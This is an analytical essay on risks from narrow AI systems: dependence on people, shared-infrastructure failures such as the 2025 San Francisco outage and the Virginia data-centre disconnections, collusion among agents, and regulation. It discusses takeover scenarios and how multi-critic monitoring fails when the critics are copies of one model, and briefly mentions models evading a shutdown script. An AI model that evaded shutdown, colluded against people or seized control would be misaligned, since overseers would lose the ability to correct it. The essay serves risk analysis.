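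Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems, and Lee agrees. As long as the number is that large, an AI would need the cooperation of people in many countries with different loyalties. Cotra worries about what happens when the number falls to thousands or hundreds, because a small group of coerced or willing helpers would then be enough.

She also points out that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control of it while still relying on people for essential physical work. Kings have always depended on the people who grew their food. In one version she and Lee discuss, an AI makes all the important decisions and directs workers through cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks this could be possible at least a decade before robots can do everything people do, though he hopes the workers wouldn't put up with it. Refusing would give them real power,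 but only if enough of them did it together.

Yamakawa suggests that people might delay AI's self-sufficiency to keep this bargaining power, but warns that the delay could create conflict with AI systems that are meant to last. Preserving the power would also require every country that makes something essential to keep turning down profitable automation.

### What dependence does for narrow systems

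No narrow AI system could maintain its own supply chain. That would require mining, refining, welding, driving, designing circuits and finding faults, and a system that could do all these unrelated jobs would by definition be general. AlphaGo, for example, could not have ordered or installed a replacement fan for one of its processors. Takeover by a single narrow system is therefore implausible. This holds even if Cotra's forecast for the next ten years is right, because that forecast relies on general-purpose systems.

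Depending on electricity, chips and people does not in itself make a narrow system careful. Dependence deters a system only if the system predicts that an action would harm the people who maintain it, connects that harm with its own shutdown, and has an objective that makes the shutdown count as a loss. Few narrow systems can do even the first of these. In 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system falsely reported five missiles. If the alarm had led to a nuclear war, the war would probably have destroyed much of the warning system too. The software would still have reported the missiles, because it only looked for the light of rocket engines.

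Making a system short-sighted makes it easier to switch off and also removes any deterrent that comes from its dependence on people. A chess robot that is rewarded only for the current game has little reason to disable its off switch, but it also loses nothing by an action that will cut off its power next week. This is a very good trade for a chess program, which can't do anything that would cut off its power. If a system controls something dangerous, the protection has to come from limits on what it can do.

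Dependence doesn't prevent misuse either, because a person who decides to misuse a program can supply the electricity it needs. Unplugging the computer that generated 40,000 toxic molecules wouldn't have erased any copies of the list that somebody had already made. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more generally that once people or other systems have acted on a harmful output, stopping the source may prevent further damage but doesn't undo the earlier consequences.

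Some errors also do their damage before anyone can shut the system down. The frantic trading at the worst point of the flash crash lasted about 15 seconds, and once a missile has left its silo, shutting down the computer that launched it does not stop it.

Narrow systems can be harder to switch off than the general models that cause more worry, because some need far less hardware. A leading language model runs on large numbers of expensive chips in data centres whose owners are easy to find, so a government that wanted to stop it would know whom to order to shut it down. But somebody could run a small open-source biological design tool on a laptop, and with a solar panel it would keep working even if the grid failed.

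## Failures that spread through shared power supplies and networks

People can switch off an AI system by cutting its power, but the failure of a shared power supply can also stop many systems at once. Shared infrastructure can lead to harm in three ways. It can fail and stop the AI systems that depend on it. AI systems can disrupt it, mostly through the data centers that house them. People can also come to rely on AI to run the infrastructure and have no good alternative when the AI stops working.

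### Common-cause failure

In a common-cause failure, many systems fail together because they rely on the same thing. Suppose a company has 1,000 driverless cars, and each has an independent 1% chance of stalling on any given day. About ten will stall on an average day, and more than 20 will stall on fewer than one day in 500. Suppose instead that the cars never stall on their own, but they all need one network connection, which has a 1% chance of failing each day. The average is still ten stalled cars a day, but all 1,000 stall together on about one day in 100 and none stall on the other days.

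Real fleets are usually somewhere in between. The last row of the table assumes that 10% of each car's risk comes from the shared connection.

| Cause of stalls | Average per day | Ordinary day | Chance that all 1,000 stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent faults only | 10 | About 10 | Practically zero |
| Shared fault only | 10 | 0 | 1 in 100 |
| 90% independent, 10% shared | 10 | About 9 | 1 in 1,000 |

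With this mixture, the whole fleet stalls about once every three years, and the company has a 48% chance of seeing no such stall in its first two years. A good record over a short period is therefore weak evidence about shared faults. Waymo's excellent crash record is similarly limited because it measures crashes per mile, not how many cars stop at once.

The worst case matters more than the average because responders can handle only a limited number of breakdowns at once. If a city's tow trucks can clear 50 cars an hour, they can clear 10 stalled cars in 12 minutes, but 1,000 would take them 20 hours.

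### San Francisco without traffic lights

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars run on their own batteries, so they could still drive. Waymo had designed them to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day.

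A Waymo car sometimes asks a remote operator to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for an answer. Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission a timeline of the outage. The first traffic signals failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began calling some of them back because its own facilities had lost power. By about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation were far above normal and operators were answering slowly. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 p.m.

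Waymo has about 70 remote operators for roughly 3,000 cars across the country, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). As a hypothetical example, if each operator could answer two requests a minute, together they could answer 140. At 130 requests a minute, hardly any car would wait long, but at 180 the backlog would grow by 40 a minute, so after ten minutes a car would join a queue of 400 and wait almost three minutes. A fairly small increase in demand can therefore turn a prompt service into a slow one.

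Between noon and 11 p.m., Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. Only 829 Waymos were in the area during those hours, so some must have stopped more than once. SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, confuses stops with cars when it describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Some stops had ordinary causes, such as congestion, and more than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself.

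The remaining stops meant that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, according to SFCTA. One Waymo delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and at least two others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the city's emergency staff called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and that one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold.

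In these accounts, the hundreds of cars appear to have failed for shared reasons rather than separately. They all followed the same cautious rule, which Waymo says had worked in smaller outages, and relied on the same few dozen people. The cars also got in one another's way. An article from Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford Law School, points out that somebody may have to move some robotaxis before others can get out, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent.

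Waymo now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests for help. The company has had other traffic problems since. KQED reports that Bilal Mahmood, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, sent a letter of inquiry about a traffic breakdown on July 4, 2026.

### A hundred stopped taxis in Wuhan

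A robotaxi failure in the Chinese city of Wuhan seems closer to the example of a single failed connection. On the evening of March 31, 2026, at least 100 cars run by the technology company Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger whose car stopped on an elevated ring road. Customer service didn't answer, and a trip that normally takes 20 minutes took almost two hours. Police reported no injuries, though videos appeared to show other vehicles hitting the stopped taxis.

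An automated message in the passenger's car mentioned a "network issue". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thinks the cars probably lost contact with the company's central systems and considers a fault in the driving software less likely. Baidu hadn't explained the outage when Wang wrote. If Zhu is right, many of the cars may have been able to drive and stopped only because a remote computer didn't respond.

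### Data centres that leave the grid together

A power failure in San Francisco disrupted computers, and the power supply in Northern Virginia, where data centres are unusually concentrated, has been disrupted by the computers it serves.

NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes an event there on July 10, 2024. NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, sets reliability standards for the continent's main power grids. At about 7 p.m., a lightning protection device failed on a high-voltage line and caused a short circuit. Equipment at the two ends of the line disconnected it, then automatically reconnected it several times in case the fault had cleared. This is normal practice, but the fault was permanent, so the line short-circuited six times in 82 seconds. Each short circuit reduced the local voltage to 25–40% of normal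 for less than a tenth of a second.

Data centres have batteries and generators to protect them against such dips. Some also have a control that counts the dips. If it detects three within a minute, it typically moves the site to backup power and keeps it there until someone reconnects it by hand. The first three dips came within 16 seconds. At the third dip, about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid and stayed off for hours. Data centres cut their demand by about 1,500 megawatts in total, roughly the output of one and a half large nuclear reactors.

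A sudden fall in demand is a problem because power stations briefly keep supplying the same amount of energy. Their generators speed up, which raises the frequency of the alternating current, and voltage rises because less power is flowing through the lines. In this incident, frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage reached 7% above normal, and operators switched off equipment to lower it. NERC judged that neither had reached a dangerous level, but warned that the risk would grow as more data centres connected to the grid.

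It did grow. The American Public Power Association reports that two such losses exceeded 1,000 megawatts in 2025 and many more exceeded 100. PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, puts one in Virginia in February 2025 at about 1,500 megawatts. NERC puts what appears to be the same event at 1,800 megawatts, according to Utility Dive.

On July 22, 2026, a mechanical failure on another line in Northern Virginia led to the largest loss in PJM's history. Data centres with a demand of 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power. This raised the voltage, which caused a second group, with a demand of 1,099 megawatts, to switch as well. PJM's total demand fell by about 3,800 megawatts, or nearly 4%. Its operators brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, and the rules allow 30.

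The second wave of disconnections is the most worrying part, because the first group of data centres created the conditions that made the next group disconnect. The disconnections soon stopped, but high voltage can bring down a grid. In April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power after a cascade of rising voltage and automatic disconnections, though it involved power plants, not data centres.

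Shalin Savalia, who designs power systems for data centres at Amazon, explains the pattern in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*. Switching to a battery costs a data centre almost nothing, while losing power to its computers could cost a great deal, so engineers chose very sensitive settings. Companies then copied their designs from site to site. Savalia thinks no individual setting was wrong, but thousands of similar devices now react to the same dip in the same way. Trading firms' separate precautions had a similar combined effect in the flash crash.

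These events don't show that AI disrupted the grid. Data centres also run services such as email, banking, video and hospital records, and the published accounts don't give AI's share of the lost demand. The devices that switched the buildings to backup power followed fixed settings. AI may not have created the problem, but it adds to it because it is a major reason so many data centres are being built.

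NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) says that large computing sites have caused significant swings in power within seconds, too fast for operators to respond. Training large AI models could plausibly cause such swings, because thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then use less power while they exchange results. NERC doesn't say how many of the swings came from training, and this kind of training mostly produces general AI systems, not narrow ones.

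### How much of the grid AI controls

There is little public evidence that AI directly controls any large power grid. Grid companies mainly use machine learning to forecast demand, wind and sunshine, to find equipment that may soon fail, and to speed up planning. Conventional software adjusts the output of power stations every few seconds, relays disconnect faulty lines in a fraction of a second, and people in control rooms make most of the larger decisions.

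Google gives AI more authority over a smaller kind of infrastructure, the cooling of its data centres. In 2016, its system recommended settings and staff decided whether to apply them. By 2018, a newer version applied them itself. Every five minutes, it takes readings from thousands of sensors, predicts how different settings would affect energy use, and chooses the ones that save the most energy within safety limits. The ordinary control system checks each instruction, and staff can take back control at any time. A mistake by this narrow system would have to get past these safeguards, and it would mostly affect one building.

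The US Department of Energy's 2024 assessment of AI in critical infrastructure covers accidental failures of AI, attacks on it, attacks that use it, and tampering with the software or data that goes into it. An accidental failure or tampering could affect many energy companies at once if they had bought the same product. The European Union's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in running electricity, gas or water supplies, road traffic or critical digital networks.

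In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several other countries published guidance on AI in industrial control systems. They advised against letting language models make safety decisions in these systems, and said operators should make sure essential work can continue if the AI fails. They also warned that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they would need in a breakdown. The guidance includes no estimate of how likely a serious failure is, so it is better evidence of what officials worry about than of how much danger there is.

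People can rely too much on software even when it isn't intelligent. On August 14, 2003, the alarm software in an Ohio power company's control room stopped working without warning. For more than an hour, the operators didn't realise that their alarms had stopped, while lines failed one after another. The blackout that followed affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. It had several other causes, including trees that had grown too close to the lines, but the operators might have stopped it if they had known what was happening.

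### The CrowdStrike update

The most widespread recent failure of this kind did not involve AI. On July 19, 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent a small data file to computers around the world that used its software. The file made the software try to read a 21st piece of information when it had only 20, which crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had crashed about 8.5 million computers by then. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, hospitals and banks. Many crashed again each time they started, so technicians had to repair them one by one. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

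A disturbance in Virginia's power grid can't travel along the wires to Japan, but a software update can reach both places within minutes, and AI systems receive updates in much the same way. After the San Francisco power cut, for instance, Waymo sent its improvements to its whole fleet. If a company updates 1% of its machines first and waits to see what happens, a fault like CrowdStrike's would stop about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike adopted staged releases like this after the crash. They work well for faults that appear at once, but they wouldn't catch one that appears only in a rare situation, such as a citywide power cut.

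### Ngo's confidence in normal mechanisms

In 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo considered a more extreme version of this risk, in which people might come to rely so heavily on services such as the internet and the electrical grid that a failure would be a global catastrophe. If a single AI system managed such a service for efficiency, one bug or virus could do enormous damage. Ngo thought the problem was fairly predictable and that normal mechanisms would handle it, especially since so many people distrust AI and doubt its robustness. He presented the whole discussion as speculative and didn't specify the mechanisms, which presumably include regulation, competition and ordinary engineering.

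The recent failures support him. None came close to a global catastrophe. Waymo resumed most of its service the next day, PJM restored its balance in minutes, and CrowdStrike withdrew its file in little more than an hour. Governments also reacted. Reuters' *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports* cites a Bloomberg report, which Reuters couldn't verify, that China stopped issuing new robotaxi permits after the Wuhan outage. AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review* says that some cities later resumed issuing them.

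The Virginia events are harder to reconcile with his view, because people had predicted the problem. NERC published its explanation in January 2025. It issued an alert that September and a stronger one in May 2026, which listed seven actions that power companies had to take. But its reliability standards didn't apply to the data centres. On July 16, 2026, the federal energy regulator ordered NERC to write standards for them. Six days later, Virginia had an event more than twice as large as the one in 2024.

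*Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) describes draft standards for computing sites that draw 50 megawatts or more. NERC and PJM both sent proposals to the federal regulator in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that PJM's filing includes requirements for data centres to stay connected through brief disturbances. NERC's first standards won't cover this, and PJM expects the NERC standards that do in 2027, about three years after the first event. Texas's own requirements took effect sooner, in August 2026.

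So the normal mechanisms do work, but in this case they took several years and needed repeated failures. That is tolerable when each failure is small enough to learn from, but much less reassuring if a system's first serious failure could be catastrophic, because nobody would get the chance to write better rules afterwards.

Distrust of AI also seems to have helped less than Ngo expected. The devices in Virginia and the CrowdStrike file weren't AI, so people watching for dangerous AI had no particular reason to look at them. In San Francisco, caution about AI was part of the problem, because Waymo had its cars check with a person as an extra precaution, and those checks overloaded the operators.

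His extreme case still seems unlikely. No single AI system runs a continent's power supply, and a blackout would have to last for weeks across many countries before it could approach a global catastrophe. The evidence therefore mostly supports the weaker concern that small faults can cause regional disruption when many systems depend on the same power supply or network.

### Why reliance makes it harder to switch off

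The more people depend on a system, the more it costs them to turn it off. Suppose a power company's AI system makes mistakes that cost $10,000 a day, and experienced staff could do the work without it for an extra $4,000 a day. The company should switch it off. Five years later, most of those staff have left, and doing the work by hand would cost an extra $30,000 a day. The system still makes the same mistakes, but the company now has a financial reason to keep it running.

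Waymo faced a small version of this choice on the night of the power cut. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Sam Cooper, who manages the company's incident response, told the city's supervisors that Waymo didn't immediately cancel trips because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations safely. That was a reasonable aim, but the delay kept more cars on the streets for longer.

If a government ordered every data centre in a region to stop drawing power from the grid at once, perhaps to halt a dangerous AI system, it could cause the same imbalance as the Virginia events. The order might not stop the AI system, because the data centres that left the grid in Virginia kept computing on their own power. It would have to cover batteries and generators too, and it would shut down banking and hospital records along with the AI unless someone had already identified which computers ran which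 services.

A planned reduction is much easier. In Québec, the public electricity company can tell cryptocurrency miners to cut their demand to 5% of its recent peak, with two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. Few other people notice when the mining stops. Planned cuts to AI would probably work better for training, which can often wait, than for a system that hospitals are using.

### What fallbacks achieve

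Manual operation is the oldest fallback. In San Francisco, police officers directed traffic and staff drove stranded Waymos away. This works on a modest scale, but in a common-cause failure, trained people are needed most when they are busiest. Since July 2026, California law has required driverless-car companies to let emergency workers reach a human operator by phone within 30 seconds. They can meet this requirement in a citywide emergency only if they have enough operators ready to answer.

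Using separate suppliers limits how far a failure spreads. The CrowdStrike file didn't affect Macs, and two of Baidu's competitors, Pony.ai and WeRide, said after the Wuhan outage that their taxis were running normally. But two suppliers can still share a weakness. If each fails 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both are down 0.01% of the time. If 10% of each supplier's failures come from something they share, such as a mobile network, both are down about 0.11% of the time, roughly eleven times as often.

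Local control removes the need for a distant connection. A car that can pull over safely when it loses contact won't block a ring road, and Zhu thinks the Wuhan cars should ideally have done this. Waymo's cars now decide for themselves more often at dark traffic lights. That should shorten the queues, but it also removes some human checks, and every car would share any mistake in the new software.

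The trouble in Virginia came from the data centres' excellent local control, which protected each site without regard to what its neighbours were doing. Savalia wants data centres to stop using controls that count voltage dips and to choose settings that suit the way power lines reconnect. He also wants them to return to the grid gradually, because several thousand megawatts coming back at once would be another shock for the operators.

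## Many narrow systems together, and narrowness as a safety rule

According to one engineer, data centres in Northern Virginia together unbalanced the grid even though none of them had a wrong setting. AI systems could have the same problem, because limits that hold for one narrow system may not hold for a group. This matters for the popular safety rule of building narrow AI systems and avoiding general ones.

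### General ability made of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer then at the University of Oxford, describes how AI could become able to do almost anything without anyone building a single general system. He pictures a large collection of services, each of which performs one kind of task for people or for other services. A driverless car that took spoken directions would work this way, with separate components for seeing, planning, recognising speech and working out what the words mean. Together, these components could take a passenger to the station, which none of them could do alone.

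The collection becomes general because it includes services that develop new services. If a user wants something that no existing system can do, development services interpret the request, ask questions, suggest a design, train and test a new system, and monitor it in use. Each system may stay narrow while the collection covers more and more tasks. Drexler expects people to automate AI research in the same piecemeal way, so the collection could also improve very quickly.

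Drexler thinks this would be safer than a single general agent. Developers could test each product before release, and a translation service would have no reason to contain the machinery for building new AI. A service whose task ends when it delivers a document also has little to gain from power over the future, much like a chess robot that earns rewards only for the current game. But he acknowledges that the services could help people do deliberate harm, and that interacting services might together start to behave like an agent nobody had designed. He says avoiding this needs further study.

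His model has held up only partly as a forecast. The leading AI companies built general models instead of collections of specialists, likely because systems learn better from many kinds of task, as ideas from one field help with others (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*). Still, general models often work with specialised tools, so groups of systems are common.

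The physicist Anthony Aguirre wants to ban the most powerful general AI, but he would allow a group of systems to have general ability together under strict conditions. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* proposes composite systems in which some parts could be neural networks that nobody understands, but no part could be close to human-level general AI on its own. People would be able to follow how the parts work together and would make the important decisions themselves. Any part that acted alone would need a guarantee, meaning a probability of failure and a good reason to believe it. Aguirre hopes that mathematical proofs about software will provide such guarantees. When he wrote, in 2025, people could prove only simple properties of quite short programs.

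### What joins the parts

Several narrow systems can together do a task that none of them can do alone, if the task splits into steps and something passes each result on to the next step. For example, one program could find recently bereaved people in public records, another could write them personal letters, and a third could send the letters and collect payments. Together the three could run a fraud, but someone who tested them separately would see a search tool, a writing aid and a billing system.

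Testing every combination of programs soon becomes impractical. Testing ten programs individually takes ten tests, but there are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ways to run three different ones in sequence. With 100 programs, there are 970,200 such sequences.

Most of those sequences do nothing useful, and long ones tend to fail. As Aguirre notes in *Keep the Future Human*, probabilities multiply, so a task with 20 steps that each succeed 97% of the time succeeds about half the time (0.97^20 ≈ 0.54). If something detects each failure and repeats the step once, a step fails 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.09% of the time, and the task succeeds about 98% of the time. Much of a group's ability therefore comes from whatever connects the systems in it.

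A person who carries results from one program to the next is slow but can stop when something looks wrong. A fixed program always joins the parts in the same way, so engineers can test the result as one larger narrow system. A general AI model can choose tools as it works, as Moulange expects to happen in biology, but then the group isn't really narrow, because it includes a general model. Programs can also interact without anyone designing them to work together, as in the flash crash, when the selling program and the high-frequency traders' programs affected one another only through the market.

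### Whether narrow agents could collude

Bengio and colleagues warn that narrow systems could also cooperate without anyone programming them to. They argue that if two AI systems can achieve their goals more easily by cooperating at people's expense, it is rational for them to do so.

They break agency into intelligence, goals, and "affordances", meaning the ways a system can act on the world. In their view, a system needs all three to escape human control, and a narrow agent usually lacks the necessary intelligence outside its own field. An agent that is good at finding flaws in software might not know how to persuade people, but colluding with an agent that does could fill that gap.

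The closest evidence comes from the simulated pricing programs that learned to keep prices high without communicating. But those programs all did the same task, and each could respond directly to the others' prices. They don't show that narrow systems with different skills would combine their skills against people. A chess program and a protein-design program couldn't use each other's skills, and neither can represent the other's existence. Bengio and colleagues limit the warning to narrow agents that try to preserve themselves, and few narrow systems have the means to do that.

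Drexler thinks collusion would be fragile even among extremely capable systems that answer questions. Collusion is harder when the systems are numerous and varied, when each makes a single decision instead of dealing with the others repeatedly, and when none can see what the others do. He therefore suggests having several different systems propose answers and several others criticise them, so that any one critic could expose a deception.

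If each of five critics has a 50% chance of going along with a deception, all five will do so only about 3% of the time (0.5^5). But this assumes they decide independently. Five copies of the same model would probably all go along or all object, so the chance of all five going along would stay close to 50%. Bengio and colleagues consider copies of one system especially likely to cooperate, because they have the same goals. Drexler's critics would have to be really different from one another, and products with different names may be similar if they run on the same general model.

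### Harm that builds up slowly

Systems can also do harm together without cooperating. Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In the decisive version, one abrupt event, usually caused by a superintelligent system, kills everyone or ruins humanity's prospects. In the accumulative version, many smaller disruptions lead more slowly to collapse. She compares these disruptions to greenhouse gas emissions, which are minor individually but significant in total. Narrow systems fit the accumulative version much better, since no single system has to be very capable.

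Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen draw a diagram of possible routes from existing AI to known existential risks. Competition over AI could raise tension between countries and make war between great powers more likely. Social media algorithms could spread misinformation that makes people less willing to follow health measures in a pandemic. Surveillance software could help a repressive government stay in power permanently, which would count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. In the diagram, relations between countries affect five of the six sources of risk, so the researchers consider them a priority for further study. But they call such comparisons "speculative at best", because the arrows don't show how strong each effect is.

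Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* lists more dramatic possibilities for narrow AI. A computer virus with some AI could adapt to many kinds of device and write convincing emails to get people to install it. Ransomware could use the money it extorts to pay people to improve it. Entertainment could become so addictive that people stop having children. Cheap armed drones could start an arms race, and narrow AI could help the secret service of a nuclear power gain control of the world.

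A list like this helps people notice neglected risks, but it is weak evidence that any of them is likely, and Turchin and Denkenberger leave the probabilities to later work. They also concede that a virus affecting only one area, such as aircraft or home robots, probably wouldn't cause extinction. Extinction would take many viruses at once, or one that could attack nearly all computerised systems, probably built to do as much damage as possible. Security companies might be able to prepare if such viruses appeared gradually, and people could turn off the most vulnerable machines. A program that could break into almost any system would also barely count as narrow.

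### One pathway, link by link

Kasirzadeh's main example is detailed enough for readers to check each step separately. It is set in 2040, after automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 and convincing fakes have made it hard to know what to believe. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts lead to economic crashes and riots, then to wars, and finally to a collapse from which the world may never recover.

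| Link | What supports it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| An attack blacks out large areas of three continents | A cascade of failures cut power to mainland Spain and Portugal in 2025 | Any deliberate attack on that scale |
| The blackouts crash the world economy | The CrowdStrike fault disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks around the world | A failure that lasted long enough to do this |
| Distrust prevents an effective response | Misinformation about COVID-19 spread widely on social media | A measure of how much AI added to it |
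| Disorder turns into major wars | Historical analogies | Evidence that blackouts would have this effect |
| Survivors can't rebuild | Countries depend on one another more than in the past | Any global collapse to learn from |

The first three links have each happened in some form, though on a much smaller scale. There is little evidence for the later ones. Kasirzadeh expects the objection that many civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. But connections also let countries help each other, and the world recovered from the pandemic. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still need to test models of these feedback loops against historical data, and she doesn't try to locate the critical thresholds.

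The links also affect one another, which makes the probability of the whole chain very hard to estimate. Suppose each of the five has a one-in-ten chance of happening once the previous one has happened. The probability of the whole chain is then 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. If years of accumulated damage raised each chance to three in ten, it would be 0.3^5, or about 1 in 400. These numbers are invented, but they support Kasirzadeh's concern that modest weaknesses in many places can combine into a large increase in risk. They also show that small errors in the guesses lead to much larger errors in the answer.

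AI's share of this risk is also unclear, because people could do much of what the scenario describes with ordinary software and propaganda. Apart from the program behind the cyberattack, the scenario includes few systems that a regulator would have good reason to ban individually.

### Aguirre's three properties

Aguirre proposes a more careful safety rule than "keep it narrow". *Keep the Future Human* describes systems by their autonomy (how independently they act), generality (how wide a range of tasks they can do) and intelligence (how well they do them). He thinks the main danger comes from systems high in all three, which he wants people not to build. Systems high in two would need careful management.

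The least problematic systems are high in only one. His examples are a bot that bids in auctions, a small language model, and AlphaGo, which he describes as capable but narrow and very controllable. He reasons that a narrow system may surprise people with its results but not with the kind of thing it does. A top chess program makes moves nobody predicted, but it will only play chess. A general model can surprise people in both ways.

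He would enforce the limit by capping computing power. He would also hold developers strictly liable for any harm caused by systems that combined all three properties, and give developers of more limited systems some legal protection.

Aguirre doesn't think tools are harmless. He compares them to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger. A powerful tool could do the work of a team of chemists willing to design a weapon, so he would restrict what developers can release to the public. He also worries about scams, manipulation, lost jobs, and machines that make life-and-death decisions. But he believes people can govern these risks, as they do the risks of other powerful technologies.

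Some very dangerous systems have only one of Aguirre's three properties. Knight Capital's router acted independently but was neither general nor intelligent. A genome design model can be very capable without acting on its own. A warning program that could launch nuclear missiles would be autonomous but could have almost no intelligence. Aguirre's classification is much better at identifying systems that people might lose control of than systems that could do great damage.

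### Why tools turn into agents

Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that tool AI could acquire some form of agency. They cite the writer Gwern Branwen, who is associated with the argument that users gain by turning tools into agents.

Part of the gain from dropping human checks is speed. If a tool takes two seconds to suggest a step and a person takes 30 seconds to check it, 100 steps take about 53 minutes with the checks and just over three minutes without them. A business whose competitors have dropped the checks will be tempted to drop its own.

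Bengio and colleagues explain how a user could use a simple program to turn a system that only answers questions into an agent. The program asks the system what an agent would do next to achieve a goal, carries out the answer, reports what happened and asks again. The combination pursues a goal even though the question-answering system hasn't changed.

Google's cooling system underwent the same change when it began to apply settings instead of recommending them. Aguirre's own account of the industry also supports Branwen's argument. He says general models had been tools largely because they weren't good enough for people to trust them with complex actions, and that companies were increasingly trying to build agents.

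Drexler is less worried, at least about the biggest decisions. He expects people to let machines make quick tactical choices in markets and on battlefields, where fast reactions are an advantage. They have less reason to hand over strategic decisions, because the stakes are higher, speed matters less, and people have time to evaluate a machine's advice. This is fairly reassuring about whether a machine will choose a country's war aims, but less so about stock trading or missile warnings, where some of the most dangerous decisions are also the quickest.

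Branwen's argument is weaker for systems that are narrow by competence. A loop around AlphaGo would let it play Go without Huang's help, but it would still have no other skills. The same loop around a general model can produce a system that writes software, sends messages and spends money.

### Narrow products built on general models

A rule that AI systems must be narrow is harder to apply when a product built for one task runs on a model that can do many. In 2026, many single-purpose products, like the railway ticket assistant, are general language models with instructions and limited access. A regulator would have to decide whether the rule covers the product or the model inside it. Covering only the product would allow any general model that has been given a single job, while covering the model would prohibit the ticket assistant along with far more dangerous systems.

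The kind of output a system produces is not much help in judging whether the system is narrow. Drexler uses machine translation to show that a system with a narrow task can safely have broad knowledge. A good translator needs to know something about chemistry, history, sport and much else, but all it does is turn one text into another. That was a good example in 2019, but a leading language model also turns text into text, and its text can be a computer program or a plan. Aguirre makes a similar point against calling language models narrow because their basic training task is to predict words. Predicting words well takes so many different abilities that the resulting model is surprisingly general.

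Developers could instead make the limit part of the system again. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a safe general AI, one that isn't an agent, to produce training examples in a single field, then training a separate narrow system on them. If developers choose the field carefully, the narrow system never gains expert knowledge of things like hacking and persuasion.

For the railway company, this would mean training a small model on questions about tickets. That would probably cost more than writing instructions for an existing model, and the small model might handle unusual questions badly. But a user couldn't get it to write a computer virus just by finding the right wording.

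### Generality compared with authority, output and connections

Another kind of rule would start from what a system can affect, whatever its range of skills. Regulators could ask about three things:

- Authority: what can the system set off without a person's approval?
- Output: what harm could someone do with what it produces?
- Connections: which other systems act on its output, and what do they all rely on?

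| System | Would a ban on general AI cover it? | Authority | Output | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | No | None outside the game | Go moves | A person at the board |
| Knight's router | No | Places trades | Stock orders | Stock exchanges |
| Genome design model | No | None | Possibly a harmful sequence | Any laboratory its user has |
| Warning program that can launch missiles | No | Launches missiles | Launch orders | Nuclear weapons |
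| Ticket assistant | Yes | None | Potentially any text | The timetable |
| General agent that can run commands | Yes | Whatever its account allows | Almost anything digital | Often the internet |

A ban on general AI would stop the ticket assistant and permit the router, the genome model and the warning program. Assessing systems by their authority and output would instead flag those three, and would raise few concerns about the ticket assistant as long as its access stayed limited.

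This approach has its own weaknesses. Somebody has to answer the questions for every use of a system, and the answers change whenever an engineer adds a connection, whereas AlphaGo lacks other skills wherever people install it.

The questions are also much harder to answer for a general system. Nobody can list everything it might produce, and it may find a way around its limits, as some models did when a script was about to shut them down. A narrow system can get around its limits only if its possible actions already include a way to do so, like the button in the simulated warehouse.

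Generality is therefore still worth regulating, mainly because it makes the other answers less certain. For AlphaGo, an engineer can settle all three questions by reading the list of moves it can output. For a general agent, the engineer would have to test whether the limits hold against both the model and its users, and repeat the tests after every update. A genome model's possible output may be enough to justify restrictions, however reliable its other limits are.

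Accumulative harm is difficult for either kind of rule, because someone has to examine all the systems together. Checking one trading program at a time would probably not have revealed the danger of the flash crash. Kasirzadeh suggests that separate bodies monitor different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators track risks to the whole financial system. NERC did something like this for the power grid. It spotted the danger in Virginia but had no authority over the data centres.
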